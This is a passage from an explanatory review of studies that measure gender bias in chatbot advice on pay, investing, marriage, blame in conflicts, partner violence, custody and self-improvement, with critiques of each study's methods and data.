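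Gendered financial advice can take other forms outside the United States. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) contains paired advice for women and men in India. Men more often got advice on retirement, investment and life insurance for their dependants, while women more often got safer options or ways to supplement an income. The advice also linked men to employment and training schemes, and women to local businesses and cooperatives.

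Some of these differences may be justified. India has financial schemes open only to women, and a chatbot should tell eligible women about them. Advising only men to buy life insurance for dependants is harder to defend, because a woman's children may also rely on her income.

### How large the effects are

The table compares the studies that report a main result for gender. It also includes one study with a result that the press has widely treated as a main result for gender.

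| Study | Gender cue | Outcome | Models | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born and colleagues, second experiment | First name and pronouns | Target salary; ranking of 25 terms | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,594 to $15,915 less for women; odds ratios from 0.61 to 2.32 |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | Stated sex | Opening salary request | Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 Plus | 111 of 400 comparisons significant, but only 40 of the 400 concern gender |
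| Geiger and colleagues | Stated pronouns, or "he" and "she" | Opening salary figure | Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | About $1,000 less for women who ask; no significant gap when the employer asks |
| Khern-am-nuai | Freelancer's profile | Hourly rate | Eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | No evidence of a gender gap |
| *Where Should I Study?* | User's profile | University programmes | Llama and Gemma | Poorer match with women's interests |
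| Etgar and colleagues | Occupation | Investment advice | GPT-4 | Alternative investments suggested to 20% against 44% |
| Foltyn and Olsson | "Man" or "woman" | Share in equity funds | 33 models | 1.8 percentage points less for women |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | "I am a man" or "I am a woman" | Share in diversified equity funds | GPT-5.2 | 0.54 percentage points less for women |

The difference between 20% and 44% is among the largest, but it comes from the study whose gender cue also carries the most other information. When researchers changed only a word, a name or a pronoun, most of the differences in money were modest. The main exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than those that Geiger and colleagues tested. The tasks in the two studies were too different to show that the gap has grown, but newer models don't always have smaller gaps.

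When studies found a gap in salary or investment advice, women were usually advised to ask for less or take less risk than men. The clearest findings of no difference come from tasks in which the model set a price for someone else's work.

### Why pay is easier to audit than priorities

An auditor can compare two salary recommendations by subtracting one from the other. This shows whether two identical candidates got different advice, even if there is no correct figure. There may not be one, since an opening request depends partly on how hard the candidate wants to push, as Geiger and colleagues point out. A woman can also check a recommended salary against published pay data for her job, but she can't use published data to check advice about how highly to rank parental leave among her priorities.

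Priorities are harder to measure and to judge. Born and colleagues had to extract employment terms from thousands of answers, group them, have models rank them and ask people what the terms implied about family roles. A different ranking is also not always worse. Suppose a chatbot advises Carolina to negotiate for two days a week at home and Rodrigo to negotiate for $10,000 in stock. If Carolina has a long commute, she may have got the better advice. The difference becomes a concern when the same split appears across thousands of women and men who haven't mentioned their commutes or families.

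Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest salary gap of the four models, less than a ninth the size of Claude's, but its rankings of priorities also followed the division between breadwinner and caregiver. An audit that recorded only salaries would have made it look much closer to neutral than it was.

Employers are also less likely to notice a difference in priorities than a difference in pay. Born and colleagues note that transparency rules and formal policies increasingly govern pay, while other terms are more often discretionary and agreed individually. A company that reviews its contracts might find that fewer women than men have stock options, but it could not tell from its records whether the women had been refused them or had followed advice to ask for something else.

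## Advice on marriage, partners and family

Advice about marriage is even harder to audit than advice about negotiating priorities, because families often expect different things of wives and husbands. A researcher can write prompts in which a man and a woman have the same job offer, but few men are pressured to resign after their wedding, so the most direct test of advice to a wife has no comparable case for a husband.

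In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas. In one, a woman married for six months writes that she doesn't want to give up the career she spent years building, but her husband and both families expect her to leave it and look after the household. In another, the user's family has found an educated, financially stable match and has already started making plans, but the user feels no emotional connection.

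The users came from ten countries. American users wrote in English and didn't name their country. For each of the other nine countries, every dilemma had three versions, one in the local language, one in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and one in English with that sentence. Two LLM judges scored each answer from 1 (strongly favours the family and community) to 5 (strongly favours the individual).

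The models mostly backed the individual, and usually supported the wife's wish to keep working. The paper reports the result for each dilemma only as a gap from a survey benchmark, but adding the benchmark back gives average scores of about 4.3 for the wife's dilemma and 4.2 for the arranged match.

The advice differed clearly by country. Over all ten dilemmas, the answers to American users averaged 4.23. When users wrote in English and named their country, the average was 4.40 for Germany, 3.50 for Japan and 3.05 for India, so Indian users got fairly balanced advice. The paper doesn't report these figures separately for the wife. The judges knew each user's country, so they may have scored the same advice differently for an Indian and a German. Writing in the local language had a smaller effect, moving Claude's advice slightly towards the family and Gemini's slightly towards the individual.

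Jeripity Venkata mainly claims that the models are more individualist than the people they advise. The gaps were largest for the wife's career (1.85 points) and the arranged match (1.78). These two figures are unreliable, because the benchmark seems to use the wrong survey questions. The paper describes question 75 of the World Values Survey as being about gender roles and question 45 about divorce. In the survey's questionnaire for that wave, question 75 is about confidence in universities and question 45 is about greater respect for authority.

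Even a sound benchmark based on a survey would not show that advice was wrong for a woman who has already said what she wants, because a survey measures what people in a country believe.

The study shows that three recent models did not generally push a reluctant wife out of her job, but not whether they would have supported a husband more firmly. The user with the arranged match could be a woman or a man. The wife's request also states her wishes, which leaves little room for a stereotype to affect the advice. By contrast, the job candidates in the study by Born and colleagues hadn't mentioned their families, and the models still ranked parental leave higher for women.

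### Married and unmarried women in South Asian languages

*Purdah and Patriarchy* (Rinki, Raj and colleagues, 2025) covers ten South Asian languages, including Hindi, Urdu and Tamil. Purdah is a set of practices that restrict women's visibility and social roles. The researchers had mT0-xxl, an open model from 2022, write stories, descriptions of hobbies and values, and daily to-do lists for people who differed in gender, religion, marital status and number of children.

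These texts only resemble advice. A to-do list suggests how a woman should spend her day, but no user had described a problem to the model. mT0-xxl is also far less capable than current chatbots.

Rinki and colleagues translated the texts into English and searched them for 923 terms that research on South Asia associates with expectations about gender, marriage and children. A group's score rises as these terms become more frequent, and rarer terms count for more. In to-do lists in the Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, women scored 0.307 and men 0.043. The women's lists featured "clean", "chore" and "housewife", while men had only a weak association with "responsibility".

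Married people had the highest score in these lists (0.206), followed by single people (0.173). A high score doesn't necessarily indicate hostility, because the terms include praise. Stories about married Hindu men featured "love" and "happy", while those about divorced and widowed women featured "lose" and "home". The most prominent term for single Muslim mothers was "isolate".

Rinki and colleagues conclude that the model's output favours marriage and stigmatises unmarried people, especially women. Their evidence is stronger for the general bias than for the claim about women, because the marital status scores combine women and men. Single men were also portrayed negatively, in stories that featured the word "lonely".

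The word list may also exaggerate the gap between women and men. One Telugu text implied that a divorced Muslim man without children would have few interests, but the list did not capture this because it was based on research that discussed childlessness as a stigma for women.

### Who is in the wrong

Researchers can get a matched comparison by describing a quarrel between two people and swapping their genders. Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) did this in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, using 29 disagreements between spouses to test 13 models, all now old. In one, a spouse insists that the other stay at home with the children, but the other wants the option to work. The model had to say which spouse was right, and the only clues to gender were names such as Emma and Henry.

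All 13 models favoured women. In disagreements between a woman and a man, the woman would win half the time if a model ignored gender. The published scores imply that she won about 55% of the time with Llama 2 70B, the least biased model, 60% with GPT-4o, and 82% with text-davinci-002, the most biased. In disagreements about childcare and chores, the woman won about two thirds of the time on average across the models.

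The models also tended to side with whoever had the traditionally female role, even if that person had a man's name. This finding comes closest to the comparison missing from Jeripity Venkata's study, because it suggests that a husband under pressure to stay at home would also get some support. But the models had to choose between the spouses, and the user was neither of them.

*Harsher on Male?*, the June 2026 study mentioned earlier, tests models' replies to users who ask about their own bad behaviour. Its test set, GAMA-Bench, has 1,298 scenarios, each with a version that begins "I am a man" and one that begins "I am a woman". In one scenario, the user keeps bees with a partner, has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else, and asks whether this was reasonable. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and six Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro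 and Kimi 2.5.

An LLM judge measured how each answer treated the user. The table shows the average gaps across the ten models.

| What the judge measured | Conflicts with a partner | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive words | 3.3 more for men | 1.2 more for men |
| Seriousness of the conduct (1 to 5) | 0.40 higher for men | 0.04 higher for men |
| Share of the answer that instructs or accuses | 14 points higher for men | 9 points higher for men |
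| Full blame on the user | 23 points higher for men | 6 points higher for men |
| Therapeutic words | 1.3 more for women | 0.9 more for women |
| Share of the answer that shows empathy | 9 points higher for women | 4 points higher for women |

The models consistently blamed men more than women, but the size of the gap varied greatly. In conflicts with a partner, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro assigned full blame to men in 77% of cases and to women in 39%. Kimi 2.5, which blamed nearly everyone, did so in 96% of cases for men and 88% for women. Versions of Qwen that reasoned at length before answering showed no consistent improvement.

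The results don't depend much on the judge. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 97.5% of the gaps kept the same direction. Three people who didn't know the users' genders also compared 200 pairs of answers, and their majority choice matched the judge's in 76% to 83% of comparisons.

### The gender of the other person

In the partner conflicts, swapping the user's gender also swaps the partner's, so the man has wronged a girlfriend and the woman a boyfriend. A model could be treating the man more harshly because he is a man or because he hurt a woman. In the public conflicts, such as stealing credit at work and disputes in the street, only the user's gender changes, and most of the gaps are much smaller.

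Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, separated the two explanations. They started with 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of a female or male poster and a female or male other person. GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen-32B and a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen then judged whether the poster was at fault.

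Making the poster a woman reduced the odds that the poster was blamed by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman had a much larger effect, multiplying the odds that the poster was blamed by 2.7 to 9.2. In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because of the rent and the student debt. All four models took his side when the partner was a boyfriend. When the partner was a girlfriend, three of them blamed him, and one described his refusal as inconsiderate.

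The bias was less common than the odds ratios make it sound. Changing one person's gender altered between 5% and 19% of verdicts, and some of those changes went against women. The net shift in women's favour was 1.7% to 5.2% of all comparisons.

A bias in favour of women does not always help the woman who is asking for advice. When the effects that Sharma and colleagues estimated are combined, the odds of being blamed were about two to six times as high for a woman in conflict with another woman as for a man in conflict with another man. A woman who asks about a quarrel with her husband may get a sympathetic answer, but if she asks about a quarrel with her sister, she may get a harsher answer than a man would get about a quarrel with his brother.

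*ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of sycophancy, found a similar pattern in posts whose genders had not been changed. Compared with human verdicts, models seemed to blame users too often when their posts mentioned a "wife" or "girlfriend", and too rarely when they mentioned a "husband". This is weaker evidence than a comparison of matched posts that differ only in gender.

Sharma and colleagues also had the models adopt 19 national personas. The larger effect, more blame when the other person is a woman, appeared for every persona in three of the four models. The fourth, the DeepSeek model, excused almost everyone and changed too few verdicts to analyse by country. The size of the effect was not clearly linked to gender equality in a country. Advice on whether to put family first therefore seems to vary with the user's country more than this bias does, although a model imitating a nationality is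 a poor substitute for real users.

### When a partner is abusive

A woman whose partner mistreats her may need a chatbot to recognise the danger and recommend acting on it. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models' answers to 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship forum with the most popular human replies. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek V3.2 and Ministral 8B, which are mostly small and cheap.

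In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top human reply called this controlling behaviour and told her to plan her exit. GPT-4.1-nano validated her feelings, then suggested couples counselling and an open conversation about boundaries.

The pattern held in a group of 153 posts where at least 70% of the human replies used words about leaving. In the top human replies, 87% of the words about leaving or staying were about leaving, compared with 34% to 57% in the models' answers. The forum is quick to recommend a break-up, and van Nuenen doesn't treat its advice as correct. He also didn't compare women with men, so advice that a frightened woman consider her husband's point of view could reflect a belief that wives should keep the peace, or the models may give everyone the same advice.

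In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) compared how models classified posts when the genders of the victim and perpetrator changed. They did not ask the models for advice. They took 475 posts with a clear victim and perpetrator and wrote a version of each for every combination of genders. They tested Grok 3, Gemini 3, Llama 4 and an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-5o in one place and GPT-4o in another.

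All four models identified partner violence slightly more often when a man mistreated a woman than when a woman mistreated a man. The rates were 16.2% and 12.2% for the OpenAI model, 19.7% and 16.4% for Grok, 32.3% and 31.5% for Gemini, and 31.1% and 30.6% for Llama. The gap was wider when the models had to classify whether the perpetrator intended to exert power and control. Llama attributed this intent to 31.9% of the men and 21.7% of the women.

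The paper emphasises a larger drop of 9.5 points in Llama's recognition of violence, but that figure compares men mistreated by women with women mistreated by women. In the paper's regressions, the odds of recognising violence against a man were 17% to 50% lower when the perpetrator was a woman rather than a man.

Prama and colleagues had no expert labels for the posts, so they cannot say whether the models missed abuse of men or overestimated abuse of women. Their results also seem to contain an error, because Gemini's figures for two women and for two men are identical on all ten measures.

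### Who should look after the children

Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, asked models to divide the care of children after a divorce under Czech law. The parents were named Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. One parent had a problem, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent. GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered every version 20 times.

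On average, every model gave Eve more time than Adam when each had the same problem. The scenario itself explains part of this, because Eve and Parent2 had taken parental leave and earned less. The neutral version shows how much:

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 35% | 33% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 49% | 32% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
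| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 41% | 39% | 42% |

The figures are the average share of care that each model gave the parent with the problem. Llama gave Eve three points more than Adam, but it also gave Parent2 three points more than Parent1, so the names made no visible difference. The names made a modest difference for GPT-5 nano and Gemini.

Claude's gap is much larger, but it may be a recording error. Claude apparently gave Adam 27% of the time when he was violent towards the other parent, and Eve 68% when she was. In the neutral version, it gave a violent Parent2 30% and the other parent 70%. Eve's 68% is so close to that 70% that the researchers' program may have recorded Adam's share as hers. Her 60% when she controlled the children's contacts also nearly matches the other parent's share in the neutral version of that case.

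Harašta and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They report averages without significance tests and say the study cannot establish causes. The gap runs in the same direction as in the studies of blame, but its size is uncertain.

### Why leniency and caregiving advice can share a source

Advising women to negotiate for flexible hours instead of equity seems to disadvantage them, while responding more gently to their bad behaviour seems to benefit them. Both could come from the stereotype that women are warm, caring and less powerful than men. A model that associates women with care may suggest parental leave to a female job candidate and recommend more time with the children for a mother. It may also attribute a woman's misconduct to hurt or insecurity. If it associates women with weakness too, it may judge a man more harshly for upsetting a woman. Glick and Fiske call this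 combination benevolent sexism.

Some of the best evidence for the connection comes from a further test by Sharma and colleagues, who asked the models to rate the other person in the conflict on scales from 1 to 10. When that person was a woman, the models rated her as more vulnerable, more in need of protection and more deserving of sympathy, by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points. They also rated her as having slightly less control over the situation and less responsibility for the conflict. The differences were small but in the same direction in all four models.

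These ratings don't prove that protectiveness caused the verdicts. Perceived harm, sympathy and reasonableness predicted a change in the verdict more consistently than perceived vulnerability did. A model that rates women as more reasonable would also side with them, even if it didn't rate them as more vulnerable.

No one has tested caregiving advice and leniency together. Born and colleagues used different models from *Harsher on Male?*, so the results can't show whether the models that steer women most strongly towards caregiving are also the most lenient towards them. If caregiving advice and leniency had a common source, they should tend to occur in the same models.

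Leniency can harm the woman who receives it, as with the wrong exam answers that models accepted from women. Suppose Carolina reads her boyfriend's messages without permission and asks a chatbot whether she overreacted. If the reply is mainly about her insecurity, she may feel better and do it again. A man who did the same and got a blunt answer would have a clearer reason to stop.

### Could real differences in risk explain the results?

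Women experience partner violence at higher rates than men, and Prama and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in three women worldwide has experienced physical or sexual violence. A model might therefore be right to take a man's threatening behaviour more seriously, because it is more likely to end in serious injury. The harsher answers would then reflect the greater danger rather than a stereotype.

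The models may treat men's behaviour as more dangerous, which might explain some of the gap in the partner conflicts but is a poor explanation for the gap in the public conflicts. If it were the reason there, the answers to men should have treated the conduct as more serious. The judge rated the answers to men and women almost equally on seriousness, with a difference of 0.04 on a five-point scale, yet the answers to men still used more punitive words and gave more instruction.

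The gaps also tended to shrink as the misconduct became more severe, whereas a concern for safety should matter most in severe cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because models already put nearly all the blame on men for severe misconduct, which leaves little room for a gap. Of the five kinds of partner conflict, minor violence had the largest gap in punitive words but the smallest gap in full blame.

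The man who refused to move near a university posed no physical danger. When Sharma and colleagues removed all romantic conflicts, making the other person a woman still multiplied the odds of blame by about two to four. The effect was larger in the full set, so something about couples, possibly including the risk of violence, seems to add to it.

A rival explanation for the custody results is that models predict what courts do. Harašta and colleagues quote Ministry of Justice figures showing that Czech mothers got sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. A model that predicts more time for mothers would be right on average. But these figures cover all divorces, so they can't be used to compare how courts treat violent mothers and violent fathers. The researchers also chose problems that, as far as they knew, equally impair mothers' and fathers' ability to care for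 children.

Real risk is therefore at most a partial explanation. It may still justify different advice in a particular case, such as when a woman describes threats.

### Children, housework and leaving work

No published audit seems to have sent chatbots matched requests from women and men about whether to have children, how to share housework or whether to leave work for a family, so the existing evidence comes from studies of other questions.

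In *Beyond Judgment* (2026), a study of mothers' use of LLMs for support, one mother said she often asked ChatGPT how to feed her underweight child because her family criticised her whenever she raised the subject. The study examines why mothers turn to chatbots and doesn't compare the advice they get with the advice fathers get.

Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini and Qwen-32B were biased towards the other person in a conflict if she was a woman, and that this bias was 5 to 7 percentage points stronger when the conflict involved housework. This result concerns verdicts on who was at fault, not advice on how to divide housework.

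In one of van Nuenen's examples, a woman's boyfriend expected her to cook, clean and travel 70 miles to his flat. When she fell short, he told her he could just hire a chef. DeepSeek V3.2's reply called this servitude and told her to run. GPT-4.1-nano's reply acknowledged the unequal work but mainly invited her to reflect on the relationship.

The wife in Jeripity Venkata's study is the most direct case of advice about leaving work, but the study has no matching case about a man. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* compares advice to women and men on ways to earn money. The advice often directed men to formal jobs outside the home and women to home-based or informal work. In one pair, the model suggested part-time jobs in nearby towns to the man, and selling homemade products, tutoring or tailoring to the woman. This implies that a woman's work should fit around her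 home, though it doesn't tell her to leave her job.

An audit of advice on having children would be harder to design than one on housework. Age limits women's fertility more sharply than men's, and pregnancy interrupts only the mother's work, so identical answers to a woman and a man of 38 could leave out something she needs to know. Researchers would have to decide in advance which differences biology explains, then look for others, such as warning only the woman about harm to her career when both parents plan to take leave.

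## Advice on self-improvement, appearance and emotional troubles

A request such as "How can I improve myself?" is more open-ended than a question about a salary or a quarrel. The chatbot has to choose a goal as well as the steps towards it, so its answer can reflect assumptions about what a woman's life should look like. Few researchers have tested such advice with matched prompts. The evidence comes mainly from a close reading of one chatbot's answers about women, reports by a consultancy and a charity, and some research on empathy.

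### Questions about "women's growth"

The close reading is the DeepSeek study mentioned earlier. Zhang and colleagues collected the chatbot's answers from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform with about 100 million monthly users, roughly 70% of them women. Users there discuss careers, marriage and feminism under the hashtag "women's growth", and some began posting screenshots of DeepSeek's answers after the chatbot appeared in January 2025.

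In May 2025 the researchers searched RedNote from ten new accounts and kept 430 relevant posts. In 313 of these, the user wanted advice from DeepSeek on self-development. In another 98, the user asked it to explain something, such as a feminist writer's ideas or a distorted beauty standard, and in the other 19, the user sought emotional support. In one of those 19, a girl with low self-esteem about her body read DeepSeek's reply aloud and was moved to tears.

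For the close reading, the researchers chose the 139 posts with the broadest questions, such as "How can women live a life without regrets?" They analysed the answers with a framework by the social economist Naila Kabeer, who defines empowerment as gaining the ability to make important life choices after having been denied it. Her framework has three parts:

- **Resources** are the material, social and human conditions that make a choice possible, such as money, skills or supportive friends.
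- **Agency** is the ability to set goals and act on them.
- **Achievements** are the results, in well-being and equality.

Kabeer's framework describes women's lives, so the researchers had to adapt it to text. They first marked each outcome that an answer presented as desirable, then noted any resources it mentioned and what it advised the woman to do.

One answer, for example, told women to list their skills and qualifications in an Excel "personal competitiveness matrix" and make an annual plan to improve them. The resources in this answer included Python, communication skills and professional certificates, the agency was planning, and the achievement was a promotion to project manager within three years and a 70% pay rise. The answer didn't mention that an employer might promote a less qualified man.

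### The goals and how to reach them

The 139 answers contained 842 goals. Zhang and colleagues classified 666 of them (79%) as adapting to existing structures, because the answers presented them without acknowledging the barriers behind gender inequality. The other 176 (21%) involved questioning or resisting those barriers. The table shows what DeepSeek emphasised in four areas of life.

| Area | Main emphasis | Goals with this emphasis |
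|---|---|---|
| Career and work | Moving up, for example by "being highly competitive" | 103 of 112 |
| Marriage and family | Managing a marriage that the answer assumes will happen | 95 of 109 |
| Money | Earning more, often through a side business | 67 of 90 |
| Social relations | Making "useful connections" | 82 of 112 |

The suggested side businesses included selling crafts and posting about fashion on social media. The career goals rarely included leadership or political authority. Under marriage and family, the answers suggested getting a prenuptial agreement, but also becoming one of the "reliable carriers sustaining family operations".

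The researchers then looked at how the answers connected resources, agency and achievements. In the most common path, which they call self-optimisation, a woman succeeds by managing herself better. One answer called poverty "Original Sin" and told women to give up watching dramas at weekends and take bookkeeping jobs. Another told women without a reliable partner by 35 to start freezing their eggs or plan for single motherhood, but left out what fertility treatment costs.

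DeepSeek both recognised an obstacle and offered a way around it for only 74 goals. It suggested, for example, finding mentors who support gender equality, answering bias with data, and using company procedures or the law. For the remaining 102, it urged women to reject social expectations, usually without mentioning money. It told them they could start again at any time by studying abroad, founding a business or getting divorced, all of which are expensive. Seven of these goals were dangerous or illegal, such as painting feminist graffiti in the Tokyo subway.

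The self-optimisation path covers exactly the 666 goals in the first category, so its 79% is the same finding counted again. The category is also broad, and includes goals such as a promotion or a prenuptial agreement, which can give a woman more power over her life even if the answer never mentions inequality. The 79% therefore shows how often DeepSeek left the barriers out, not how much of its advice was bad for women.

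### How readers reacted

The researchers classed 289 of the 430 posts sharing DeepSeek's answers as positive, 135 as neutral and 6 as negative. Four of the negative posts objected to career advice that assumed women should balance work and family. The other two concerned relationships. DeepSeek had suggested that a woman in a toxic relationship "give him space", while it advised men in similar situations to "document evidence" and contact the authorities. This is the study's only comparison with advice to men, and it rests on users' accounts.

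Zhang and colleagues also coded 3,211 comments on the 139 posts. About 49% endorsed the advice, 16% rejected it, 8% qualified or adapted it, and 27% took no clear position. More than half of the endorsements gave no reason, only a remark like "Awesome" or an emoji. Readers who gave a reason most often said the advice had moved or comforted them, and others found it practical.

Some readers noticed the missing resources. One asked how people with only a primary education could be expected to "read more books". Another thought that following the plan would take "an extraordinarily high-energy East Asian woman".

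The researchers suggest that the advice was popular partly because self-improvement was already a dominant theme on RedNote. The comments only partly support this. About half of the approving comments concerned advice to redefine one's identity, which made up a small share of the goals. Nearly three quarters of the rejections were of suggestions to subvert social norms. Readers seem to have reacted most strongly, both for and against, to the less common advice, while routine advice on skills and planning drew fewer comments than its share of the answers would suggest.

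### What advice to women can reveal on its own

Comparing answers to prompts that are identical except for the user's gender can reveal only differences between those answers. If DeepSeek's advice to both women and men presupposes that they will marry, the comparison will not reveal that assumption. Zhang and colleagues could find it because they examined the assumptions behind each answer. This also let them notice that the advice on egg freezing left out the price, which would be an omission whether or not a man got similar advice.

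However, the study has no matched answers to men, so it can't rule out that DeepSeek tells anyone who asks about self-improvement to rank their skills in a spreadsheet and find a second source of income. If so, the advice might still be unrealistic, but a stereotype about women wouldn't explain it.

The questions also invited generalisations. The researchers excluded 56 posts about self-development that wasn't specific to women, such as learning to swim. That was reasonable for a study of women's growth, but the remaining questions were already about women's lives. A chatbot has to say something about women in general to answer "How can women live a life without regrets?", whereas a model that ranks parental leave higher for a job candidate because she is called Emily adds a generalisation that wasn't in the question.

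The answers are also not a representative sample of what DeepSeek tells women. People tend to share answers they find striking, and RedNote's search function returned only some of the relevant posts. The screenshots sometimes left out the full prompt or the earlier conversation, so a user who got the line about poverty may have asked DeepSeek to be harsh. The answers date from early 2025, and later versions of the model may respond differently.

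### LLYC's comparison of advice to girls and boys

*The illusion of AI, an uncomfortable reflection* (2026), by the communications consultancy LLYC, compares the two genders. LLYC released the study, which it also calls "Illusion of Equality", for International Women's Day in March. The study used 100 open questions on subjects such as mental health, friendship, love and self-esteem, and varied the user's country (12 in all) and age group (16 to 20 or 21 to 25). GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3 8B produced 9,600 answers in total, which LLYC sorted into 34 topics, largely by counting words.

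The report gives the most detail on appearance. When young people asked about problems such as fear of certain places or being misunderstood, clothes came up more often in the models' answers to girls than to boys. Llama 3 8B mentioned clothing or fashion in 15% of its answers to girls and 8% of its answers to boys. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the figures were 10% and 7%. One reply suggested that the way a girl dressed might explain why people misunderstood her.

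The gap was very small for physical appearance, which the five models mentioned in an average of about 15% of answers to girls and 14% of answers to boys. They differed more in how they described a good body, which tended to be strong and useful when the user was a boy, and unique and authentic when the user was a girl.

The models also recommended physical activity to boys more often than to girls. In Spanish-speaking countries, they did so in 21% of answers to boys and 10% of answers to girls. The gap was smaller in English-speaking countries, where the rates were 33% for boys and 27% for girls. LLYC says this happened even with questions such as how to get over a break-up.

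The report describes a chatbot that acts like a friend to girls and a coach to boys. The models used phrases such as "I understand you" 2.5 times as often with girls, and gave boys more direct instructions. Some of these differences are smaller than this description suggests. The models appealed to friendship in a third of their answers to young women, but at most 13% more often than in their answers to young men.

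The models advised girls to seek outside support and reinforcement three times as often as they advised boys to, and advised boys to work on listening and empathy six times as often as girls. LLYC concludes that girls learn to depend on other people's approval. But seeking support is usually good advice for an unhappy teenager, and the difference could just as plausibly mean that boys got this advice too rarely.

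### The 56% figure

LLYC's best-known result, given in the headline of the study's announcement, *AI amplifies gender bias for young women* (2026), is that AI treats young women as fragile in 56% of cases. According to the full report, this happened "in identical scenarios" and almost four times as often as with boys.

56% of answers presented women as vulnerable, while 16% presented men as resilient or invulnerable. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't show how much more often the models described women as fragile than they did men. For that comparison, LLYC would need to report how often the models presented men as vulnerable.

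The scenarios don't appear to have been identical either. Both figures seem to come from a separate set of 954 answers to users who, according to LLYC, had no counterpart of the other gender. The male users included an incel, a man accused of harassment and a divorced victim of domestic violence. The female users included a feminist and a victim of gender violence. A model that calls a victim of violence vulnerable may be describing her situation, and it would be strange for it to call a man accused of harassment vulnerable too.

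The rest of the report is hard to check. It contains no significance tests, no measure of how reliably the answers were coded, and only a few of the prompts. Many results are ratios without the underlying rates, so "three times more" could mean 3% against 1% or 60% against 20%. The report also doesn't explain its total of 9,600 answers. Putting 100 questions to five models for 12 countries and two age groups would give 12,000, even before any comparison between girls and boys.

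The clothing result is the most believable because LLYC gives the rates for each model, and they all show a gap in the same direction. If each model gave about 960 answers per gender, a gap as large as 15% versus 8% would be unlikely to arise by chance. This assumes that the answers were independent, but many responded to the same question from users of different ages and countries.

In LLYC's comparison, the least biased models depend on the type of bias measured. LLYC reports that Grok and GPT-5.1 gave different answers to girls and boys more often than Llama and Mistral did. But Llama and Mistral showed a larger gap in references to clothing, making nearly twice as many to girls as to boys, compared with about 1.4 times as many for Grok and GPT-5.1.

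### Plan International's test of ChatGPT

In October 2026 the children's rights organisation Plan International published a test of ChatGPT 5.3. According to Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish news report, ChatGPT suggested careers such as nursing and childcare to users who identified as girls, and careers such as medicine and firefighting to boys. It also encouraged boys to ask for higher pay. Nursing and medicine both suit someone who wants to care for patients, but doctors have more authority and usually earn more.

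When users asked about controlling their weight, ChatGPT more often recommended lighter exercise, such as walking and dancing, to girls, and strength training and competitive sport to boys. It sometimes warned girls about eating disorders but never warned boys. The researchers said this could strengthen the mistaken belief that eating disorders mainly affect girls. This concern does not settle whether the warnings to girls were justified.

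The testers used a private browser window so that earlier conversations couldn't affect the answers. Answers still vary randomly, and Demokraatti's article doesn't include the number of prompts or repetitions. That number matters for a result like the one on eating disorders. Suppose ChatGPT warned three girls out of ten and no boys out of ten. If gender made no difference, all three warnings would go to the same gender about 21% of the time. If it warned 30 girls out of 100 and no boys out of 100, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

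The test was part of a larger project that also included a survey of about 100 young people on four continents. According to the respondents, more than half of young people use AI for emotional support. *Un nuevo informe revela sesgos de género en la IA* (Sisó, 2026) adds that the report found gaps in how ChatGPT protects adolescents.

On the same day, Europa Press' *La IA aconseja música a las chicas y deporte a los chicos* (2026) reported a study in which ChatGPT answered the same question by suggesting music to girls and sport to boys. In its example, an adolescent girl tells the chatbot that she feels "sad and useless". The advice to boys resembles LLYC's finding that boys with emotional problems are more often told to exercise. The study may be Plan International's own test, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation of that test.

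### Whether men get less empathy

Mattson, Weng and Ren (2025), in *Unveiling Gender Dynamics for Mental Health Posts in Social Media*, examined whether chatbots respond to women with more warmth, which could leave men in distress worse off. They gave 434 posts from Reddit forums on mental health, mental illness, suicide and self-harm to ChatGPT, Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) and Inflection Pi, a chatbot designed to be empathetic. A machine learning system then scored the empathy of the chatbots' replies and of the replies people had written on Reddit.

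Pi was the most empathetic of the three chatbots, but all three showed more empathy towards posts by women than posts by men, as did people on Reddit. In an interview with Fordham University, Ren attributed the chatbots' behaviour to human biases in their training data.

The study can't establish that, because the women and men wrote different posts. If the women described their feelings in more detail, both chatbots and human readers could have picked up on those feelings without reacting to gender, which would explain why they showed the same pattern. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to change only the poster's gender, as Sharma and colleagues did with Reddit posts about conflicts. The chatbots are also old, since Google dropped the name Bard in early 2024.

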